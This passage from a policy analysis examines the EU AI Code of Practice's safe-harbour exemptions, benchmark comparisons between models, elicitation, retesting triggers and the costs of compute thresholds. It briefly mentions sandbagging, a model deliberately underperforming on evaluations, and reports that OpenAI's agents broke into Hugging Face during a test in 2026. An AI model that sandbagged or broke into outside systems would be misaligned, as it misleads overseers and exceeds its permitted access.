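- **Its history.** Either the model was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models.
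- **Visibility.** The signatory knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for any model on which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters.
- **No contrary evidence.** There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The market-date route admits models that never went through the code's assessment. Without it, signatories would have had nothing to compare their models with when the code began. The drafters may also have thought that wide use without a disaster was some evidence of a model's safety, but it is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. It is weaker still if attackers can now combine an old model with better tools than they had in 2025. A developer must stop using an old model for comparison if it has reasonable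 grounds to think the risks unacceptable, but Appendix 2 does not require a new full assessment to check. The route matters less each year, because only models about as weak as those of mid-2025 can qualify through it.

Under the visibility condition, a start-up can rarely use a rival's closed model as its reference, even if the AI Office has a full report on that model.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference. The new model is "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three further conditions:

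- **No new way to cause harm.** After identifying the new model's risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different scenario from those that apply to the reference.
- **No higher scores.** On relevant light-weight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, all of the new model's scores are at or below the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
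- **No other worrying difference.** The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The developer must also include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, but the code doesn't specify how wide. The margin conflicts slightly with the benchmark condition, which on its own could let a model qualify by scoring half a point above the reference. The margin suggests that even a model scoring half a point below might fail. The stricter reading fits the purpose better, since uncertainty about a model is a reason to test it more.

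### What the developer is spared

A model that qualifies is exempt from four duties:

- The developer does not need outside evaluators to test the model for that risk before release.
- After release, it does not have to give independent evaluators free access for research on that risk, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- It does not have to update the Model Report every six months, provided the model qualifies on every risk that the developer has identified. This duty applies only to a developer's most capable models, so it makes no difference to a small model released beside a large one.
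- It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If all of its models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its company-wide safety framework either.

The developer must still do the rest of the work, including its own risk assessment, incident reporting and the Model Report. It can write one report for several models if readers couldn't understand the assessment of one without the others.

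The exemption mainly removes outside scrutiny, so it saves the developer less than it first appears. It also shuts out the outside evaluators, who are the people most likely to notice if the developer has claimed it wrongly. The remaining check is the Model Report, where the developer has to explain how the reference model and the new model each meet their conditions and why no outside evaluator took part. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day the model goes on the market, but the code does not require the developer to wait for the office's approval before release.

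### The exemption from security duties

Under a separate rule on protecting models against theft, a model is exempt from the code's entire security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The open model can come from any company, and the developer needs no special visibility into it.

The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. The threshold also rises without anyone revising it, because each better open model makes more closed models exempt.

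The exemption's weak point is the word "inferior", because the code does not specify a benchmark, a margin or what to do when a model is worse than the open one at most tasks but better at breaking into computers. A cautious developer would claim the exemption only if its model was worse on every dangerous ability. The commitment also covers more than theft, including measures against insiders who tamper with a model's training, and a better open model does not protect customers from a sabotaged one.

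### Which steps are rules and which are judgement

Most of the steps in deciding whether a model qualifies for the exemption are standards in Kaplow's sense, though the exemption looks like a fixed threshold because the result is a yes or no.

| Step | Fixed in advance | Left to the developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a reference | Market date, or a completed assessment and a report to the AI Office | Whether there are grounds to think its risks unacceptable |
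| Knowing the reference | Own models count automatically | How much information about another company's model is enough |
| Comparing scenarios | Must follow risk identification | Whether a scenario is "materially different" |
| Comparing scores | All scores must be at or below the reference's | Which benchmarks are relevant, what error is "negligible", which gains are "minor" |
| Safety margin | There must be one | How wide it is |
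| Effect of qualifying | The list of duties that fall away | None |
| Security exemption | One better downloadable model is enough | How to compare the capabilities |

Developers have the most freedom in choosing benchmarks. If a developer runs 15 and reports only the 10 on which the new model did worse, the claim will look sound to a reader who does not know about the other five. To help them apply the code consistently, the signatories have set up a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. An agreed list of benchmarks and a standard margin would replace two of these judgements with rules.

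The code is also unclear about whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. That depends on whether a shortened assessment counts as completing the full process. If it does, small gains could accumulate. For example, if each of five successive models scores 2 points higher than the one before, and the developer treats each gain as minor, the fifth model is 10 points above the original reference, the only model that outsiders tested. A developer can avoid this by comparing every new model with the original reference.

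### One developer, three models

Suppose a developer releases three models called Large, Medium and Small, all trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer puts Large through the full assessment, brings in outside evaluators and sends the AI Office a Model Report. Large can then serve as the reference for the other two.

The developer first identifies the scenarios that apply to each model. These are probably the same if all three models run only on its own servers. If it publishes Medium's parameters, users can remove the safeguards, and Medium fails the comparison whatever its scores. Small could also fail if it is so cheap to run that a criminal could use thousands of copies at once for fraud, which was impractical at Large's price.

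Suppose neither problem arises. For the cyber risk, the developer runs all three models on a benchmark of 200 tasks. Large completes 120 (60%), Medium 116 (58%) and Small 82 (41%).

Medium's score is lower than Large's, so it appears to qualify. But the 200 tasks are a sample of all the tasks the developer might have set, and another 200 could have put Medium ahead. To see how far ahead it might really be, treat the two scores as coming from independent samples. The standard error of the difference is

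√[p_L(1 − p_L)/n + p_M(1 − p_M)/n] = √[0.24/200 + 0.2436/200] = 0.049,

where p_L and p_M are the two scores and n is the number of tasks for each model. A one-sided 95% bound lies 1.645 standard errors above the measured difference. That is 8.1 points above −2, or about +6. The test is therefore consistent with Medium being about 6 points better than Large. The same calculation for Small gives a bound of −11, so Small is clearly weaker on this benchmark.

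If the developer wanted the bound for Medium to be no higher than zero, Medium would have to complete 103 tasks or fewer, a score of 51.5%. A developer could instead decide that a true advantage of up to 3 points would not materially increase the risk, and run enough tasks to rule out anything larger. If the two models score the same, at about 60%, the number needed is

n = (1.645 / 0.03)² × (0.24 + 0.24) ≈ 1,440 tasks per model.

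Many tests of dangerous abilities have far fewer tasks than that. A realistic cyber task can take a model hours and use a lot of computing power.

### What paired tasks change

The developer can do much better without writing any new tasks, because both models attempted the same 200. On many of these tasks, both models succeed or both fail, and only the rest count towards the difference between the models.

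Suppose that both models complete 98 tasks and both fail 62. Large alone completes 22 and Medium alone completes 18. They disagree on 40 tasks, or 20%. With D as the share of tasks on which they disagree and d as the difference between the scores, the standard error is

√[(D − d²)/n] = √[(0.20 − 0.0004)/200] = 0.032.

The bound falls from about 6 points to 3.2. If the models disagreed on only 10% of the tasks, the bound would be 1.7 points. Two models from one family are likely to disagree less often than unrelated models, particularly if the developer trained one to imitate the other.

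This table shows how many tasks each model must be tested on to rule out an advantage of a given size, if both models score 60%.

| Largest advantage to rule out | Independent samples | Same tasks, 20% disagreement | Same tasks, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 520 | 220 | 110 |
| 3 points | 1,440 | 600 | 300 |
| 2 points | 3,250 | 1,350 | 680 |
| 1 point | 13,000 | 5,410 | 2,710 |

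These are minimum figures. If Medium is exactly as good as Large, its measured score will be above Large's about half the time, and in those cases it will fail even with 1,440 tasks. To give an equally capable model an 80% chance of qualifying, the developer would need about 3,300 independent tasks, or about 1,370 paired ones at 20% disagreement.

Running the same 200 tasks several times averages out random variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only those 200 tasks. Near-duplicate tasks have the same weakness, because ten versions of one puzzle provide less evidence than ten different puzzles.

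The code requires all scores to be at or below the reference's, so the developer will have several benchmarks. The developer does not need a stricter bound on each one to keep misses down. If Medium is truly more than 3 points better on one benchmark, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that benchmark, and therefore of qualifying overall. However, adding benchmarks makes a harmless model more likely to fail one by bad luck.

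A difference in benchmark scores doesn't measure a difference in danger. A 3-point advantage on a hacking benchmark might be trivial, or it might include the one task that makes an attack possible. The developer has to justify its margin by what the tasks involve, and it should do so before seeing the scores.

### Getting the model to do its best

A larger sample does not correct a test that understates what the model can do. The benchmarks behind a claim of similar safety have to meet the code's full evaluation standards, even though the code calls them light-weight. A developer therefore can't support the claim with a rough score from the middle of training.

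Those standards include elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out all that a model can do. The developer must make at least as much effort as the relevant attackers could, and its tools and software must at least match those it expects people to use with the model. The code mentions several methods: giving the model more computing time per task, changing its prompts, giving it tools, fine-tuning it for the task, and adding scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, run code and try again. As in outside testing, evaluators should have the version with the fewest safeguards. They also have to reduce the chance of sandbagging.

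In a comparison, unequal effort matters as much as low effort. Suppose the developer spent weeks building scaffolding for Large and then ran Medium with the default settings. If the same work would have raised Medium's score by 5 points, Medium's real score is 63% and it should not have qualified. Running ten thousand tasks would not reveal the mistake, because the results would still understate Medium's ability.

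Giving both models today's best methods solves that problem but could make it easier for Medium to qualify. Better scaffolding might raise Large's score from 60% to 70%, although the developer accepted Large's risks when it scored 60%. If Large can now do much more, the developer should first ask whether it is still a safe reference.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and EU rules, treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do. OpenAI also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out. Under the same approach, a model would not qualify for a safe harbour if the evidence were inconclusive.

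Good elicitation also takes time, and the code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. A developer that built its tests for Large can reuse much of that work on Medium, so the screen should take less effort than a fresh evaluation, but still far more than a FLOP count.

### The record to keep

Someone who was not there should be able to repeat the comparison and reach the same answer. A useful record would contain:

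- the exact versions of both models, because the code compares single versions and a later update may behave differently;
- the condition under which the reference qualifies, and the risks for which it does;
- every benchmark that the developer ran, including those it left out of the argument, and the reasons for choosing them;
- the margin and the date on which the developer fixed it;
- each model's result on each task, since totals are not enough for a paired comparison;
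- the elicitation methods used on each model, with the computing budget, the tools and the attempts that failed;
- the known differences between the models, and why the developer thinks they do not matter;
- the events that would make the conclusion invalid, such as new tools or a public release of the parameters.

Much of this overlaps with what the code already requires. The Model Report has to include all results relevant to understanding the risks, how the developer scored and elicited the model, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The developer also has to keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The code does not list task-by-task results, but without them neither the AI Office nor anyone else can check the paired calculation.

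### A fixed-score screen for developers behind the frontier

The code's comparison assumes that the developer already has an accepted model. Many companies do not, because they have never built anything near the frontier. METR's template is for them. A company can adopt it as its own policy and fill in the blanks, and under it the company treats a model as safe to develop and release, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, while three conditions hold:

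- The model scores below a general capability threshold on every benchmark of knowledge, mathematics and programming in the policy.
- It scores below a "pre-hazard" threshold on every low-cost benchmark related to a specific danger, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

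The training-data condition covers specialised models that the benchmarks would miss, but METR notes that biological design tools may need checks beyond those in the template.

The template leaves the thresholds blank and lists reference scores beside them to help a company choose. All of the scores come from models released in 2024, so they don't show how current frontier models perform.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Threshold it belongs to | Reference scores in the template |
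|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | General capability | GPT-4o 85.7%, o1 91.8% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | General capability | GPT-4o 76.6% |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | General capability | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| ProtocolQA | Correcting laboratory procedures | Pre-hazard, biology | Human experts 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Pre-hazard, biology | Human experts 38.4%, o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
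| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | Pre-hazard, AI research | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

METR advises setting the pre-hazard thresholds well below the scores of human experts and reference models. Suppose a company chooses 45% for ProtocolQA and 12% for BioLP-Bench. A model that scores 41% and 15% fails the screen, because exceeding either threshold is enough.

A company that fills in the template also has to test its model the same way the reference models were tested. The ProtocolQA scores for o1-preview and GPT-4o come from asking each question 32 times and taking the most common answer, while the BioLP-Bench scores come from a single attempt. A developer that asks each ProtocolQA question once would probably get a lower score than the template's method would give, and could wrongly conclude that its model was far from the threshold.

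Testing against a fixed score requires fewer tasks than comparing with a reference model because the developer measures only one model. Estimating a score near 60% to within 3 points takes about 720 independent tasks, half as many per model as in an independent comparison of two models. Fixed scores also make it easier to plan ahead. Under the template, the company works out how its models' scores rise with training compute so that it can forecast which training run will cross a threshold.

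If any condition fails, the company starts a fuller evaluation. Its evaluators look for tasks that a model would have to master before it could cause the harm in question, and try to show that the model cannot do them. They must try as hard as a malicious actor with the model's parameters might, including by fine-tuning the model and connecting it to whatever tools help most. A company committee and an outside organisation then review the evaluators' report and decide which dangerous abilities they can rule out. For any ability they cannot rule out, the company must put safeguards in place, or stop development and release until it has. METR warns that these fuller measures may be inadequate for companies building the most advanced models.

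Under the template, the company publishes its benchmark scores with each model and shows them to an outside auditor every three to six months. Outsiders therefore learn more about each model than they would about a similarly safe model under the code, which doesn't require the developer to publish that model's summary. However, the template is voluntary, and nobody can fine a company for setting its thresholds too high.

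### When to test again

A test result is valid only for the model tested, and developers keep improving their models after release. Each company's policy therefore needs a trigger for new testing. The trigger works like a safe harbour threshold, because the developer can rely on the old result until a model reaches the trigger.

Early policies used numerical thresholds to decide when to test a model again. Google DeepMind's first framework, of May 2024, aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase meant a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. Anthropic's policy until February 2026 called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework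 called for one after a twofold increase or a major algorithmic breakthrough.

These figures lead to very different amounts of testing. A hundredfold increase in effective compute passes the sixfold trigger twice, the fourfold trigger three times and the twofold trigger six times. The companies have since moved towards triggers that depend on their own judgement.

| Company | Main triggers in late 2026 | Earlier numerical trigger |
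|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every 3–6 months; a separate analysis for a significantly more capable public model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal one poses significantly greater risks | 4× effective compute, or six months of improvements |
| OpenAI | A six-monthly check on whether to update Model Reports; lighter tests when a model or its risks may have changed; a safety review before each wider stage of access | 2× effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
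| Google DeepMind | First external release; meaningful new capabilities; a model reaching a "tracked" level of capability | 6× effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its 8 July version, sets a fixed schedule for Risk Reports, which cover all of the company's publicly released models and the riskiest ones in internal use. Anthropic can assess similar models together. Between reports, the trigger is Anthropic's own finding that a model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed in public, a phrase the policy does not quantify. The policy also changed more broadly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 policy separates what the company will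 do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

OpenAI uses the code's exemption directly. Its framework says that a Model Report needs no six-monthly update if the model is similarly safe or safer under Appendix 2. The framework also has a looser version of another exemption. The code waives the update if a model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, whereas OpenAI's framework requires only that the model's capabilities have not materially changed. If OpenAI gave an existing model access to new tools without retraining it, the code would require an update, but OpenAI's framework might not. As a signatory, OpenAI has committed itself to the code's version.

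In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which covers its most serious risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, describes a safety review each time a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release, which ties testing to who can use the model and what systems it can access.

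Google DeepMind dropped its fixed multiple in stages. In the second version of its framework, from February 2025, it promised to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly" and to evaluate any that might show an exceptional increase in capability. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a lower tier of tracked capability levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, a model that reaches one of these levels gets a proportionate assessment before it comes near the critical levels that call for the strictest safeguards.

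Abandoning the multiples made sense because effective compute is hard to measure and misses gains from better tools or longer reasoning. But outsiders who learned that a company had used five times the effective compute could tell that it had met a fourfold trigger. They have no comparable way to tell whether a model is "significantly more capable". Anthropic's schedule is easier to check because anyone can see whether a report has appeared within six months.

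A developer can use both kinds of trigger. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the EU code, calls for lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools or becomes available to new groups of staff. It requires a full assessment if these tests or other information point to a material change. METR does not present the sample as its own recommendation, but the combination makes sense because the numerical triggers guarantee that somebody looks at the model, and the developer can then judge how much more testing it needs.

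## Low-risk models that fail to qualify

A harmless model can face the full duties even when the developer counts its FLOP correctly and the regulator applies the rule as written. This happens when the frontier moves past a fixed threshold, when a developer trains inefficiently, when a very large model has a harmless purpose, or when a model fails a comparison test by chance.

### A fixed line and a moving frontier

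The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier when legislators chose it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 (2023) took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that xAI's Grok-3 (February 2025) took 4.6 × 10^26. Model B, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would have used about as much training compute as GPT-4 in 2023. By February 2025 it would have had less than a twentieth of Grok-3's compute but still been at twice the threshold.

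Under the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced at any given time, because legislators would have named a particular date if they had meant one. The bar in the definition therefore rises as the frontier advances, but the presumption stays at 10^25 until somebody changes it. More models will then exceed the presumption's threshold without meeting the definition, making them false alarms by the Act's own standard.

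In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They thought that a threshold below the frontier would give a large margin of safety but would also be the most likely to burden harmless models. A threshold set at the frontier is below it once the frontier has risen tenfold, which takes about 20 months at fourfold growth a year. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the 2024 rate, a training run that cost $7 million in 2024 costs about $3.5 million in 2026, and smaller firms start to exceed the threshold.

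### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thinks used less but may have reached that threshold. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number in late 2026 is presumably higher. Of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure, nine are below 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twice the threshold.

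When a developer publishes too little, Epoch often infers the compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The developer knows the actual figure, so it can tell whether its model is under the threshold. But a regulator who relies on outside estimates will sometimes mistakenly question a developer whose model is under the threshold.

In July 2025, the independent experts who had chaired the work on the safety chapter of the Code of Practice published a statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that they had assumed "only about 5-15 providers" would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover much more than the most advanced models, and mentioned estimates of hundreds of models above it within a few years.

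The chairs counted companies and Epoch counts models, so the two counts are not directly comparable. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers, which is within the chairs' range, and some of those developers may not offer their models in the EU. The chairs' assumption about the number of companies therefore still looked reasonable in mid-2025. However, the 12 developers averaged nearly three models each above the threshold, and much of the testing has to cover each model separately.

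The American line of 10^26 is at an earlier stage of the same process. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many notable models will cross it in three scenarios, which differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many of them keep up with the leader. (A notable model is one that is, for example, highly cited, widely used or the best of its time.)

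| Scenario | Largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

These forecasts probably understate the number of models a regulator would see once the threshold is well below the frontier, because smaller models are less likely to count as notable. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. Epoch also counts a model and its later refinements as one model, whereas a law might count them separately.

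There is some evidence that the number of models above 10^26 has grown more slowly than Epoch's median forecast, which was about 10 by 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. A law firm's article, republished on Mondaq after Illinois passed its law in July 2026, said that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26. That is an impression, not a count, and developers often keep their compute secret. But slower growth would fit with OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5.

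### Compute that buys little capability, or harmless capability

Two developers can use the same amount of compute and get models of different ability. Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute was known. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a typical model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. Meta's Llama-3 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP but scored like a typical model trained with 2.6 × 10^25. Some of this gap is error in the method, and the rest is a difference in how much ability each company got from its compute.

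Suppose a developer's methods are as inefficient as Llama-3's appear to be, so that it needs about 1.5 times the usual compute to reach a given level of ability. To match a typical model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would be exempt in the EU, it has to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and so takes on the full duties, although its model is no more dangerous. An inexperienced developer is more likely to be in this position than an established one, and less likely to have staff who know how to do the paperwork.

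The start-up Inflection AI may have trained a weaker model that was at the 10^25 FLOP threshold and a stronger one that was below it. It reported that Inflection-2 took 10^25 FLOP, and later said that Inflection-2.5, which did better on a range of benchmarks, had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 anyway, because it assumes that a better model must have used at least as much compute as its predecessor.

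A large model can also be good at something that does little harm. For now this is a narrow problem in the EU. Most specialised models, such as those that only transcribe speech, are not general-purpose, so the rules don't cover them whatever their size. Epoch also looked for models above 10^25 FLOP in audio, biology and game-playing and found none, and it thinks no image generator has reached that threshold. The exceptions are video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, which are on the list of 33, although Epoch calls their inclusion speculative.

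Most tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons are irrelevant to a video generator. But it might help someone deceive voters, and harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory of the code must consider. A better rule would drop the irrelevant tests and keep the one for manipulation, which a single FLOP threshold cannot do.

### Equal models that fail by chance

The Code of Practice's comparison requires a new model to score no higher than its reference on any benchmark. A model exactly as capable as its reference will score higher on any one benchmark about half the time, and so fail the comparison. If the benchmarks are independent, it passes all k of them with probability of about 0.5^k, which is about 3% for five benchmarks.

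The rule could instead allow for chance by setting a margin above the reference score that an equally capable model would stay within 95% of the time. Such a model would then pass five independent benchmarks with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%.

| Number of independent benchmarks | Equal model passes with no allowance | Equal model passes with a 95% allowance on each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
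| 5 | 3% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 46% |

To give an equal model a 95% chance of passing all five, the rule would need an allowance of about 99% on each.

Scores on real benchmarks are correlated, which raises these figures. If luck affected all five scores identically, the model would qualify as often as it would with one benchmark, 50% of the time without an allowance and 95% with it. With a correlation of 0.5, the figures are about 17% and 83%.

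The figure depends on the correlation between the benchmarks' chance errors, though, not between their scores. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, but two benchmarks made of different tasks can still have separate sampling errors. Errors can be shared if, for example, the tasks overlap or the new model gets better tools than the reference during a testing session. The true figure for a model that equals the reference on every benchmark may therefore be nearer to 3% than the strong correlation between scores suggests.

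An allowance reduces false alarms, but it also lets some more capable models qualify. With 200 tasks per benchmark, and two models that disagree on a fifth of them, the 95% allowance is about 5 points. A model that is truly 5 points better on one benchmark and equal on the other four would qualify about 41% of the time, even if that one benchmark measures hacking.

The code's safety margin works in the opposite direction. If a developer has to be 95% confident that the new model is no better on each benchmark, an equal model passes each one only 5% of the time and all five about once in three million attempts. With the same 200 tasks, a model would have to be about 11 points worse on every benchmark to have an 80% chance of qualifying, or about 4 points worse with 1,440 tasks. On this reading, a model has to be clearly weaker to count as "similarly safe" in practice. Two models are rarely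 equal on every benchmark anyway, so the developer often has to rely on the code's permission to disregard minor gains.

### Why most of the models caught can be low-risk

In the illustrative figures used earlier, 2% of models are dangerous, and the screen raises a false alarm on 20% of harmless models and misses 5% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, 19 of the 20 dangerous ones fail to qualify, along with 196 of the 980 harmless ones. The full duties therefore apply to 215 models, of which 196, or about 91%, are low-risk.

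The rule spares 80% of low-risk models, but nine in ten of the models it affects are low-risk, so its supporters and opponents can both cite accurate figures. The second figure is high mainly because dangerous models are rare, and it would stay high even with a much better screen. If the rule caught only 5% of low-risk models, 72% of the models it caught would still be low-risk. The false-alarm rate would have to be under 2% to bring that share below half.

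The 91% figure does not show that the rule is bad. Reviewers would examine 50 models to find one dangerous one without the screen, and they examine about 11 with it. At €1 million a review, finding each dangerous model costs about €11 million and prevents €800 million of harm. By the earlier break-even formula, a review pays for itself even if only one in 800 reviewed models is dangerous.

This does depend on reviews costing what the example assumes, and a false alarm can cost a lot more than the review itself.

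### What a false alarm costs

Delay is probably the largest burden for a developer who did not expect to be above the threshold. A signatory of the code must finalise its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must also complete the full risk assessment, including about 20 business days of testing, before release. A large company can do much of this during training, but a company that discovers late in training that it will cross the threshold has to postpone its release.

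Suppose each review delays a release by four weeks, and each week of delay costs the developer €2 million in lost revenue. Each review then costs €9 million instead of €1 million, and the 215 reviews cost about €1.9 billion. They are still worth doing if a dangerous model would cause €1 billion of harm, because they prevent about €15 billion of harm. If it would cause €100 million, they prevent only about €1.5 billion, and the rule costs more than it saves. Lost revenue is an imperfect measure of the cost to society, since some customers will use another model in the meantime.

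Duplicate testing is a burden even for companies used to the process. If Medium, in the earlier example, fails its comparison with Large because of one unlucky benchmark result, outside evaluators have to repeat on Medium whatever part of their work on Large does not carry over. Several models can also need extra work at once. Under the code, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, a reference model can lose its safe status. The developer then has six months to find another reference for every model that depended on it, including harmless ones, or to complete all the work those models had skipped.

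Developers may also respond by not releasing a model in a particular market, or by stopping training just short of the threshold. This mostly harms users, who get a weaker model or none. Nobody can count these cases reliably, because companies do not have to announce models they decide against releasing and may blame regulation for commercial decisions.

False alarms also take reviewers away from dangerous models. Suppose a regulator can properly review only 100 models. If 215 fail to qualify, 19 of them dangerous, and the regulator picks 100 at random, it will review about 9 of the dangerous ones. If a better screen cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5%, only 68 models would fail to qualify, and the regulator could review all of them. With fixed staff, false alarms can leave dangerous models unreviewed, and the screen's miss rate does not include these.

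The European AI Office could well have this problem. In 2025 the chairs said that the Office had an excellent but small staff, and that constant deadlines left nobody free to follow the frontier of AI development. They supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. A unit of that size could assign six or seven people to each of 15 providers, but with 200 models above the threshold it would have one person for every two models. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported in July 2026 that a panel of 60 independent experts would also support the enforcement work and had held its first meeting.

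### Contesting the classification

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model should be exempt from the full duties. It must show that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It can submit its arguments with its notification to the Commission, which is due within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or the developer learning that it will. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, it rejects them and the full duties remain.

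Heim and Koessler think the procedure makes sense because compute is a crude measure of risk. A developer who shows that its model is low-risk can stop the further evaluations and drop any extra security measures it had already taken. They give model evaluations and risk assessments as examples of evidence the developer could use, so it may have to do much of the work it wants to be exempted from.

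The Act defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models, so the natural evidence of low risk is a comparison with them. Model B's developer could show that its model scores far below current leaders on general benchmarks and on tests of each specified risk, and explain why the model needed so much compute to reach that level. A developer of a video generator could argue that its model cannot write code or give laboratory instructions, but would still have to address the risk of manipulation.

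Timing makes the presumption harder to rebut. A developer that can see before training that a run will cross the threshold has to notify the Commission then, before there is a model to test, so its arguments would have to rest on forecasts from smaller models. A developer that waits for test results has less time before release. The duties apply while the Commission considers the rebuttal, and the Act as adopted in 2024 sets no deadline for its answer. The chairs asked the Commission to set up a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for contesting the presumption. A rebuttal that succeeds after three months saves the developer later updates and monitoring but little of the work before release.

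The word "exceptionally" also poses a difficulty. It suits a threshold that covers a dozen models, one or two of which are unusual. If hundreds of models exceed the threshold and most are well behind the frontier, exceptions would have to become routine, and the Commission would again be judging models one at a time.

Developers also have little practice to go by, because enforcement is so new. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some concerned safety and security, while others asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their missing summaries of training data. Rebuttals may also leave little public trace. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model that avoided that classification by rebuttal would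 not appear on it. Later developers would learn the Commission's reasoning only if the Commission or the successful company chose to explain it.

### Graduated duties

A rule-maker can also reduce the burden of a false alarm by requiring less at the first threshold. Heim and Koessler wanted the Code of Practice to do this by using test results to decide which safeguards a model above the compute line needs. The final code does so in part, because developers have to add safeguards only if they assess the risk as unacceptable. The developer of a harmless model above the line must therefore test and report on it, but does not face unnecessary restrictions.

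The revenue threshold in California, New York and Illinois exempts small companies from the most expensive requirements, but it offers no relief for a large company's low-risk models.

Excusing models after a light second test is risky, and whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on the cost of delay. Suppose the 215 models in the example take a second test that costs €100,000 per model, raises a false alarm on 20% of the harmless models and misses 5% of the dangerous ones. The number of full reviews falls from 215 to about 57, which saves about €136 million after paying for the tests. But the second test also excuses about one more dangerous model, at an expected cost of about €760 million. To be worth using, it would have to miss fewer than 1% of dangerous models. If each avoided review also saves €8 million in delay, the saving rises to about €1.4 billion, which is enough to justify the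 5% miss rate.

The chairs suggested that the Commission could offer relief without changing the Act by publishing enforcement priorities. These would state that the Commission interprets the systemic-risk duties as covering only risks specific to frontier capabilities, which could reassure Model B's developer. However, a statement of priorities is weaker than an exemption, because the duties would still apply if the Commission changed its priorities.

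### Lines that move with the frontier

A relative threshold is a fraction, such as one-tenth, of the largest training run so far. It rises in proportion to the largest run, so a model that starts above the threshold can later fall below it and qualify for the safe harbour without anyone having to contest its classification.

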